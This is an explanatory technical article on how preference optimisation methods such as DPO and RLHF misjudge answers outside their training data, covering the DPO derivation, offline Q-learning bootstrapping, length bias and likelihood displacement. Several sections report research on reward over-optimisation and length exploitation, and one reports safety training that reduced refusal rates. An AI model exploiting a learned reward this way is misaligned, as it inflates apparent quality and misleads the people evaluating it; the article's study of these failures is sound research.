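# Out-of-distribution bootstrapping in preference optimisation: how a model's own answers distort its training signal

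## What is out-of-distribution bootstrapping in preference optimisation?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes answers like it more probable. Out-of-distribution bootstrapping is one way this can go wrong. The comparisons cover a limited range of answers, and training soon pushes the model to write answers outside that range, where the reward learned from the comparisons can be very inaccurate. These errors affect what the model writes and, if training continues on the model's own answers, what it learns next.

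Length is the best-known case. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on two public sets of human comparisons, one of dialogue and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were only about 5 per cent longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue set and 8 per cent longer in the summaries, but after training, the models wrote answers about twice as long. Length is a spurious feature here because it predicts which answer wins without making the answer better. Researchers usually call it length exploitation when answers grow longer and earn more reward but their quality does not keep up.

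Park and colleagues linked the result to "out-of-distribution bootstrapping" without defining the phrase. Working out what it could mean requires knowing how comparisons become a reward and where the model's own answers enter the process.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, one labelled chosen (y_w, for "winner") and the other rejected (y_l, for "loser"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer suggests a polite apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected answer suggests saying that the student was busy and the professor will have to deal with it. Developers like such data because people can usually say which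 of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer.

To turn pairs into scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

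When the gap between the two rewards is zero, the labeller is equally likely to choose either answer. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 per cent chance. Assuming that the labeller perceives each reward with a random error from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the answer whose perceived reward is larger, gives exactly this formula.

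The model's predictions depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO below depends on this. The model also assumes that all the labels reflect one consistent scale, which a group of labellers may not have. Zeng and colleagues describe three labellers whose pooled votes no set of rewards can reproduce. Each labeller is consistent, but together they favour answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, by two to one each time.

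A reward model is a separate network that learns the scores. It often starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and training adjusts its parameters φ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the chosen answer in each pair scores well above the rejected one. An answer is out of distribution when it is unlike the answers in the dataset D. The loss averages only over pairs in D, so it does not directly constrain the scores of out-of-distribution answers.

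### From a reward to a policy

The language model in training is the policy, π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over answers. A frozen copy from before this stage of training serves as the reference model, π_ref. The standard objective is a high reward at a modest distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

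The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the log of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability for the same answer. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The setting β controls how heavily this divergence is penalised.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Concern about out-of-distribution answers therefore dates back to the objective itself. But the penalty limits only distance, so a policy can stay fairly close to the reference model and still produce answers that the reward model overrates. If this continues, the learned reward keeps rising while true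 quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises the objective directly. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model therefore has to score new answers from a policy that keeps changing.

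Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same objective but removes the separate reward model and the sampling. The derivation takes five steps.

1. For any given reward r, the best policy has a closed form. Collecting terms, the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

   $$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

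   where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective peaks when π equals π_r.

2. Taking logs and rearranging expresses the reward through its own best policy:

   $$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

   Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute.

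3. Z(x) is the same for all answers to one prompt. In the gap between two rewards it cancels:

   $$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

4. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that gap, so σ of the right-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers y_w. The reward has dropped out, and policies alone remain.

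5. Putting the network in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown best policy turns each term on the right into something a computer can work out. That term is the implicit reward of an answer:

   $$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

   Making the observed labels as probable as possible then gives the DPO loss, which is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of r_φ:

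   $$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The formula in step 1 also shows that a small difference in reward can cause a large change in relative probability. With β at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The increase is the same even if the 0.5 difference is an error in the reward.

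Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer in a pair ten times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer half as probable. Their implicit rewards are then 0.23 and −0.07, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen answer a 57 per cent chance of being preferred. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and each chosen answer has a 50 per cent chance. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs in which the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward.

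Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that every reward function consistent with Bradley–Terry has an equivalent, differing only by a constant per prompt, that some policy expresses as its implicit reward. A policy trained with DPO is therefore also a complete reward model. Its score for any answer, even one unlike anything in the training pairs, can be computed from the answer's probability before and after training. Because the score measures only how far training has raised that probability, a DPO policy that overrates an answer also writes it more often than before.

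### One round, and many rounds

In its original form DPO is offline. It trains on a fixed set of pairs and never samples an answer from the policy.

```
ONE ROUND OF OFFLINE DPO
input: fixed preference pairs D, reference model ref, setting β
policy ← copy of ref
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of (prompt, chosen, rejected) from D
    compute the DPO loss from policy and ref
    adjust policy to lower the loss
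output: policy
```

Ideally, the answers in D come from the reference model itself. In practice, people reuse public datasets, so the mismatch exists before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues used summary comparisons with answers from a different, though similarly trained, model, and dialogue comparisons with answers from an unknown large model. For the dialogue task, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers and used it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch somewhat.

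The gap widens as the policy changes. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as the main weakness of static datasets. The common response is to collect new pairs from the current policy, whose answers are called on-policy answers. Iterated preference optimisation repeats this cycle of sampling, labelling and training. The version below follows the algorithm of Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, without two safeguards that they added.

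```
ITERATED PREFERENCE OPTIMISATION
input: prompts X, starting model policy[0], a labeller, setting β
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    for each prompt in X:
        sample K answers from policy[t-1]
        labeller scores the K answers
        chosen ← highest score;  rejected ← lowest score
    ref ← policy[t-1]
    policy[t] ← one round of DPO on the new pairs, starting from ref
```

The loop replaces the reference model each round, so the penalty measures distance from the previous round's policy and nothing holds the policy near the model it started from. If the reward stayed fixed and every round reached its optimum, each round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and T rounds would produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by T. Ten rounds at β = 0.5, for example, would match one round at β = 0.05. Real rounds stop short of the optimum and the reward rarely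 stays fixed, but repeated rounds still tend to move the policy further from the starting model. Some developers keep the original reference model throughout, although Liu and colleagues report one comparison in which the changing reference gave better results.

People run the loop to correct for out-of-distribution answers, since every new pair contains the kind of answer the policy now writes. But the pairs are only as good as their labels, and the labeller may be judging answers unlike any it learned from.

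### Who supplies the labels

Several kinds of labeller can fill the slot in the loop:

- People can read the new answers and compare them. This is slow and expensive, and people have biases of their own (the taste for slightly longer answers was theirs to begin with), but their judgement does not come out of the training run.
- A fixed reward model, trained once on earlier human comparisons, can score answers in bulk. It stays the same from round to round while the answers move away from those it learned from.
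- Another language model can act as judge, with a prompt that asks it to compare or grade the answers.
- The policy can judge its own answers in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe a "self-rewarding" model, due to Yuan and colleagues, that writes prompts and answers and then grades the answers on a five-point scale.
- The policy's implicit reward can rank the answers with no judging prompt at all. Chen and colleagues do this, and in round t they compute the score from the two most recent policies, policy[t-1] over policy[t-2].

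The implicit reward is the easiest of these to obtain, since one round of DPO already produces it. It also seems to be somewhat less reliable than a separate reward model when the answers or prompts change. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that the two fit their training data about equally well, but that across five out-of-distribution settings the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at worst. These losses are modest, but in a loop the mislabelled pairs become training data, and errors in the same direction would do more damage than the same number scattered at random. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that relying heavily on the implicit reward can corrupt what the model learned earlier.

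### How researchers measure the result

Nobody can observe true quality directly, so most experiments report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge, often another language model, prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates of about 61 per cent for DPO and 57 per cent for PPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge and human-written summaries as the baseline. Zeng and colleagues cite a later direct comparison on a dialogue dataset, in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42 per cent of cases and the DPO model's in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. They conclude that reinforcement learning, with its on-policy answers, is needed to get the best performance from a model. The two results come from different tasks and models, so it remains unclear how much DPO loses by never sampling answers during training.

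Answer length can also distort win rates. Rafailov and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries. People preferred the DPO summary 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 47 per cent of the time, but 54 per cent when a sentence added to its prompt also asked which summary was more concise. Park and colleagues cite earlier work with GPT-4 as judge, in which the win rates of a set of mid-sized models had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) in their answers.

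A training method that merely lengthens answers can therefore look like an improvement. The length-controlled win rate is meant to correct for this by statistically estimating how often a model would win comparisons if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the self-labelling loop of Chen and colleagues raised this rate by 8.02 and 9.35 percentage points for two models, so a model can learn something useful from its own implicit reward. However, their loop included a length penalty and a share of the original human pairs, so the gain does not show that the loop is safe without them. The correction also covers only length, and would miss an increase in bullet points or flattery, for example.

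### Bootstrapping in offline Q-learning

The word "bootstrapping" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means training an estimate on targets that contain the estimate itself. Q-learning is the standard example. An agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and lands in a new state s′. The function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. Training pulls each estimate towards the target

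$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The first term is measured, and the second is the current estimate of the next state's value. This works when the algorithm keeps collecting new experience, because bad estimates lead to bad outcomes, which then correct the estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm collects no new experience and learns only from a fixed log of another agent's behaviour.

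Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, explained why Q-learning often fails in that setting. The maximum in the target runs over all possible actions, including many that nobody took in the log, and the Q-function has not been trained on those. Some of its estimates for them are too high and some too low. The maximum selects the high ones, so the errors do not average out. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but their maximum is +1 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The inflated value then goes into the target for the previous state, and from there into the target for the state before that.

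Kumar and colleagues put the accumulation into one inequality. Let ζ_k(s, a) be the total error of the estimate after k iterations, and δ_k(s, a) the new error made in iteration k, when the function fails to match its own target. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Old errors carry over, discounted by γ, and new errors add to them. If the new error never exceeded δ, the total could reach δ/(1−γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99. Outside the data, even that ceiling is uncertain because training never directly reduces δ there. The inequality is only an upper bound, so it allows errors to build up but doesn't prove that they will.

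Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on logs of an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The estimated values climbed to enormous positive numbers while the actual returns were negative. Enlarging the log did not help, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add that ordinary algorithms can do very well when the log comes from an agent that acts uniformly at random, because then no action is missing from the data. They also explain that the problem is specific to the offline setting because an agent confined to a log cannot try an overrated action, see that its return is lower than estimated and correct the estimate.

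### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Park and colleagues do not cite this work when they use the phrase, so the link to Q-learning is an inference, though the terms match closely. A prompt corresponds to a state, an answer to an action, the preference pairs to the log, and the learned reward to the Q-function. In both settings, optimisation searches for high scores under an estimate that is reliable only near its data, and so finds overestimates. During offline training, the Q-function is evaluated only on states from the log, but with actions unlike those in the log. Likewise, a policy often gets prompts much like those in its training data but gives answers unlike the ones there.

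The analogy fails for a single round of offline DPO because no estimate from one step serves as a target for the next, which is the feature that gave bootstrapping its name. Every target in the DPO loss is a label that somebody fixed before training began, so nothing in the procedure corresponds to the recursion for ζ. The loss also never evaluates an answer sampled from the policy, and there is no next state because the whole answer counts as one action. Each token can be treated as an action instead, and Liu and colleagues report a theoretical result that DPO fits that picture too, but the targets are still the fixed human labels.

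A mistaken preference for very long answers therefore cannot contaminate the data in a single round, because the policy's long answers never enter it. The policy still has the error, and sampling from it can reveal this. Park and colleagues scored such samples with the implicit reward and found that the reward depended on length, while this dependence was weak or absent on the dataset's own answers.

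The iterated loop feeds the policy's output back into training, which makes it resemble Q-learning much more closely. The resemblance is closest when the implicit reward supplies the labels, because the estimate from one round then determines the targets of the next, and taking the highest of K scores corresponds to the maximum in Q-learning's update. But Q-learning passes on the size of an overestimate, so its estimates can grow without bound, whereas a preference pair records only which answer won. An answer overrated by 100 gets the same label as one overrated by 0.1. Errors in the loop therefore accumulate through which answers keep winning and how far the policy moves towards them.

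Sampling from the current policy does not by itself restore the self-correction of online reinforcement learning. A robot gets feedback from its environment when a bad action makes it fall over, but a language model gets feedback on a bad answer only from the labeller. The amount of correction therefore depends on how independent the labeller is of the policy's errors. People can supply a good deal of it. A fixed reward model has the same blind spots in every round, and when the implicit reward is used, the labels come from the same estimate they are meant to correct.

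The phrase covers both extrapolation and feedback. In extrapolation, the reward learned from a fixed set of preference pairs is inaccurate for answers unlike those in the set, and the policy moves towards answers whose reward is too high. This can happen in a single round of offline DPO. In feedback, those answers are labelled and used as training data, so errors in one round affect the training targets in the next. This requires at least one further round, and only feedback is bootstrapping in the Q-learning sense. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model can write answers of twice the normal length after one round with no feedback, while a loop with accurate labels can train on the model's own answers over several rounds and reduce an error caused by extrapolation.

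## Why does the learned reward misjudge answers that were never compared?

For many prompts, the preference data contain only one pair of answers. The reward model's loss and the DPO loss depend only on the reward gap within each pair, so adding 10 to the reward of a third answer would change neither loss.

Preference data determine the reward gap between two answers to a prompt only if a chain of comparisons connects them, as when labellers compare A with B and B with C. More comparisons therefore help only with the answers they connect. The rewards of a whole connected group can move up or down together without changing the predicted label for any comparison, and an answer that nobody compared is a group of one. A language model can write far more answers than anyone could compare, so nearly all of them are in that position.

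The rewards of answers that were never compared depend on how the network generalises from its training pairs. The same parameters compute every reward, so an update that widens the gap in one pair also changes the rewards of other answers. Developers rely on this, because a reward model that learned only about its training pairs would be useless for scoring new answers. But the training loss is computed only on the compared pairs, so it can be the same whether the generalisation to other answers is right or wrong.

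### A counterexample with three answers

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared two sets of policies. One contains every policy that PPO can reach by optimising a reward model trained on a given dataset. The other contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. By their Theorem 4.1, the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, and some that PPO can't.

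The first part of the proof reuses the closed form from the derivation of DPO. A policy that PPO finds is optimal for some reward that fits the pairs as well as possible. The policy's implicit reward equals that reward, up to a constant per prompt, so the policy also minimises the DPO loss. Removing the separate reward model therefore offers no protection in principle, because DPO can also produce any policy that exploits a flaw in a reward model.

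Xu and colleagues gave an example with one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. The data contained a single pair, in which A beat B, so C was not compared with either.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss here is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is lowest when b is zero, whatever the value of a, and it does not include C's probability. PPO can't produce the middle row because the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and C's reference probability is zero.

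Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, replied that DPO can't produce it either. Their Theorem 6 says that if the reference model gives an out-of-distribution answer zero probability, so does the DPO policy. They looked at the steps of training, where the probability π_i of answer i changes by

$$\Delta\pi_i = \gamma\,\pi_i\Big(w_i - \sum_j w_j\pi_j\Big)$$

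Here w_i is the net push that the pairs give to answer i (zero if no pair contains it) and γ reflects the step size. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero throughout training.

Xu and colleagues are right about which policies minimise the loss, and Ma and colleagues are right about where training can go from the reference model. But the example needs a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns (rounding aside), because its softmax turns every score into a positive number. When all the reference probabilities are positive, the strict inclusion disappears. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss is then the best policy for its own implicit reward, which fits the pairs equally well, so PPO could in principle reach it too.

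A small change to the example shows that the underlying problem remains. Let the reference probabilities be 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with β at 0.1.

| | A (won) | B (lost) | C (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Policy P | 0.1 | about 0 | 0.9 |
| Implicit rewards under P | −0.16 | very low | 0.45 |
| Policy Q | 0.99 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Implicit rewards under Q | 0.07 | very low | 0 |

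The loss formula is the same as before. If P gives B a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, its loss is 0.12, down from 0.69 at the start of training, and the loss keeps falling towards zero as B becomes rarer. Q has the same loss if it makes B equally rare relative to A, even though only P gives C a much higher reward than the answer people chose.

P minimises the loss, but training would not necessarily reach it. In Ma and colleagues' formula, C loses probability as soon as A is more likely than B. For instance, raising A's score by 2 and lowering B's by 2 gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.003, which is close to Q. However, the formula assumes that an update to one answer's score barely affects the others. To reach P, the update has to raise C's probability through parameters that the answers share. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of the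 theorem, that it considers only the endpoint of training and not how a policy would get there.

Experiments on artificial tasks have given mixed results. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible answers each, using preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of some answers that no pair contained, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. Ma and colleagues built a less extreme version with 20 prompts and 20 answers, and hid up to 40 per cent of the prompt–answer combinations from training. The average reward under DPO was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20 per cent hidden and 4.71 with 40 per cent hidden, and they saw no apparent problem. But average reward can miss the problem, because it need not fall if the hidden answers that gain probability happen to be decent. They had also made their reference model by running DPO for 300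 steps, so the baseline may already have included some of the effect.

### What the KL penalty still adds

If both methods can reach the same policies, they differ mainly in where they measure departure from the reference model. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to those. If the policy has drifted to P, nine samples in ten are C, and each receives a penalty of 0.1 × log(0.9/0.01), or 0.45. P would be the best policy only if the reward model scored C 0.61 higher than A. If the reward model scored A and C equally, the best policy would give C a probability of about 2 per cent once B's had become negligible.

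Offline DPO never computes this penalty for C. It uses β only in the implicit rewards of A and B, so P and Q have the same loss even though their KL divergences from the reference model are 3.9 and 0.7.

Xu and colleagues found that the separate reward model in their artificial task also overrated answers outside the data, but that PPO kept the probability of those answers low, which they attribute to the KL penalty. Ma and colleagues likewise attribute PPO's advantage to staying near the reference model and not to its loss, so their conclusions differ less than their theorems imply. But the protection is limited. If the reward model scored C higher than A by 1.0, the best policy would write C more than 99 per cent of the time even with the penalty.

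Results on a real dataset are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers, starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. DPO produced safe answers 55.4 per cent of the time and PPO 99.5 per cent. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8 per cent, and repeated rounds of DPO on newly labelled answers made it as safe as PPO. They attribute the first improvement to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data, but fine-tuning on safe answers would probably make the model safer anyway.

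### How a small length bias can grow

Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.005 for every token in an answer, and that chosen answers in the data are on average 4 tokens longer than rejected ones. A 4-token difference adds 0.02 to the reward, which gives the longer answer a 50.5 per cent chance of winning. If every pair differed by exactly 4 tokens, it would take about 40,000 comparisons for that preference to be two standard errors above 50 per cent.

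An answer that is 200 tokens longer than another gets a reward that is 1.0 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the longer answer's odds relative to the shorter one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The effect on typical answers depends on how much the reference model's answers vary in length. If their lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the best policy's answers are on average 125 tokens longer than the reference model's.

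The average gap of 4 tokens doesn't show whether people would like 200 extra tokens. A reward that rose for the first 20 extra tokens and then stayed flat would fit short gaps just as well as one that kept rising. Real datasets also contain pairs with much larger gaps, which give some information about long answers, as would pairs labelled as ties. But the policy can still write answers longer than any in the data.

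A reward that keeps rising with length can break the derivation of DPO. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, points out that the normalising constant Z(x) may not exist unless something bounds the length of answers or the reward decays with length. In the invented example, each extra token multiplies an answer's weight by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the reference model has the same chance of stopping after every token and its answers average more than about 20 tokens, the probability of longer answers shrinks more slowly than their weight grows. Z(x) is then infinite and no best policy exists. Real models don't stop at a constant rate, and developers cap the length of answers, so in practice such a reward would push answers towards the cap.

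### When both compared answers lose probability

DPO pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, but an update can lower both. If both answers start at a log-probability of −100, and the chosen one falls to −110 while the rejected one falls to −130, the loss still improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on data the model had not trained on.

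Probabilities must sum to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, some other answer becomes more likely. Both compared answers then have negative implicit rewards, and the other answer has a positive one. Likelihood displacement can therefore give an answer that was never compared a higher reward than the winner, as it does in policy P.

Some displacement is to be expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it is inevitable, which rests on the identity

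$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

Training can only lower the average log-probability of the reference model's own answers. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen answers, those answers are roughly typical of it, so the argument applies to them too. But chosen answers needn't be typical, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues found groups of pairs for which training raised the chosen answers' probability.

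Displacement does no harm if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when those answers are much worse, and they found catastrophic displacement even in very simple cases. They trained models on a single prompt asking them to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

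| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

Their explanation starts from how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the preceding text into a vector h, and a token's score is the inner product of h with that token's own vector. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the score of every token whose vector points that way, whether or not it was in the pair.

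A made-up example with one-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Let "Yes" be +1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2, and start with h at 0, so that each has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. When h reaches 1, the probabilities are 0.84 for "Yes", 0.11 for "No" and 0.04 for "Never". "No" is now almost three times as likely as "Never", as intended, but both have lost most of their probability to "Yes".

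For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similarity score from the vectors h at each token. They summed the vectors in each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. They then sorted the answer pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict displacement.

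In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. Such pairs are the ones that teach a model not to pad its answers. If training on them also lowers the probability of the shorter, chosen answer, they may do less to prevent length exploitation than their number suggests. Razin, Malladi and colleagues did not test this.

In a safety test, two models were trained to refuse unsafe requests. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, and some of the probability that refusals lost went to harmful answers.

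### Where the lost probability goes

Yan and colleagues describe the process in three stages. The rejected answer's probability drops sharply, training then does little more than suppress rejected answers, and the probability they lose spreads to unseen ones. They trained a small network on 4 prompts with 10 possible answers, two of which never appeared in a pair. The chosen answers gained probability at first but later lost it to the unseen answers.

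Their explanation compares how steeply the loss changes with each answer's probability. The slope for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π⁺/π⁻, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and this factor grows without limit as π⁻ approaches zero. The ratio is correct but may exaggerate the imbalance, because a softmax network's scores respond to the slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities, which are always equal in size. The toy experiment is better evidence than the ratio, although with only two unseen answers it can't show whether the lost probability spreads out or concentrates.

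Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that pushing down a rejected answer concentrates probability on the likeliest token. With a softmax, a gradient step that lowers one token's probability also raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest token gains most. If five possible next tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, one large step (of size 1) against the last changes them to about 0.71, 0.16, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token started at only 0.01, so nearly all of the likeliest token's gain came from the three tokens that no label had rejected.

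Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It does more damage to the other tokens when the rejected one was already rare, as is common when the pairs come from another model. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which complicates the effect, but the probabilities of all the answers they tracked still fell during training. They suggest that the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model, which may be repeated phrases. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also concludes that lost probability can move to answers that were likely from the start, even if nobody preferred them. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), squeezing gets stronger as training continues because DPO keeps making rejected answers rarer.

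On-policy pairs should reduce squeezing because the rejected answer starts out fairly likely. In Yan and colleagues' toy model, the effects were mild when both answers were likely at the start. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues sampled the refusals in their safety experiment from the models themselves, and refusal rates still collapsed. On-policy sampling prevents pairs of rare answers, but it can produce pairs of very similar answers, which are prone to displacement for a different reason.

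### Implicit and separate rewards on unfamiliar answers

Separate reward models also have to generalise beyond the pairs they were trained on, so it matters which kind of reward model does this better. Lin and colleagues found a small but very consistent gap on out-of-distribution data. The separate reward model did better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons on that data, compared with 52 per cent on familiar data.

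Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute these errors to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores the vector h for the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one wording may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. They prove that in an extreme case, where each training answer is a single token and the vectors h stay fixed, the implicit reward never exceeds 50 per cent accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from training. A separate reward model can rank those pairs correctly if the vectors are well arranged.

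In a controlled test, a separate reward model and an implicit reward were both trained to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, then tested on paraphrased answers. The separate reward model ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit reward ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, far worse than guessing, which means it had almost completely reversed the preference.

Tests on ordinary chat data gave smaller differences, including one in the opposite direction. The differences are between average accuracies for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

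| Test answers | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin, Lin and colleagues leave the last row largely unexplained, but they rule out a popular explanation for the implicit reward's weakness, that the model must learn to write good answers to recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on new examples, against 98.0 per cent for the separate reward model, although the model it was computed from could not produce any correct routes.

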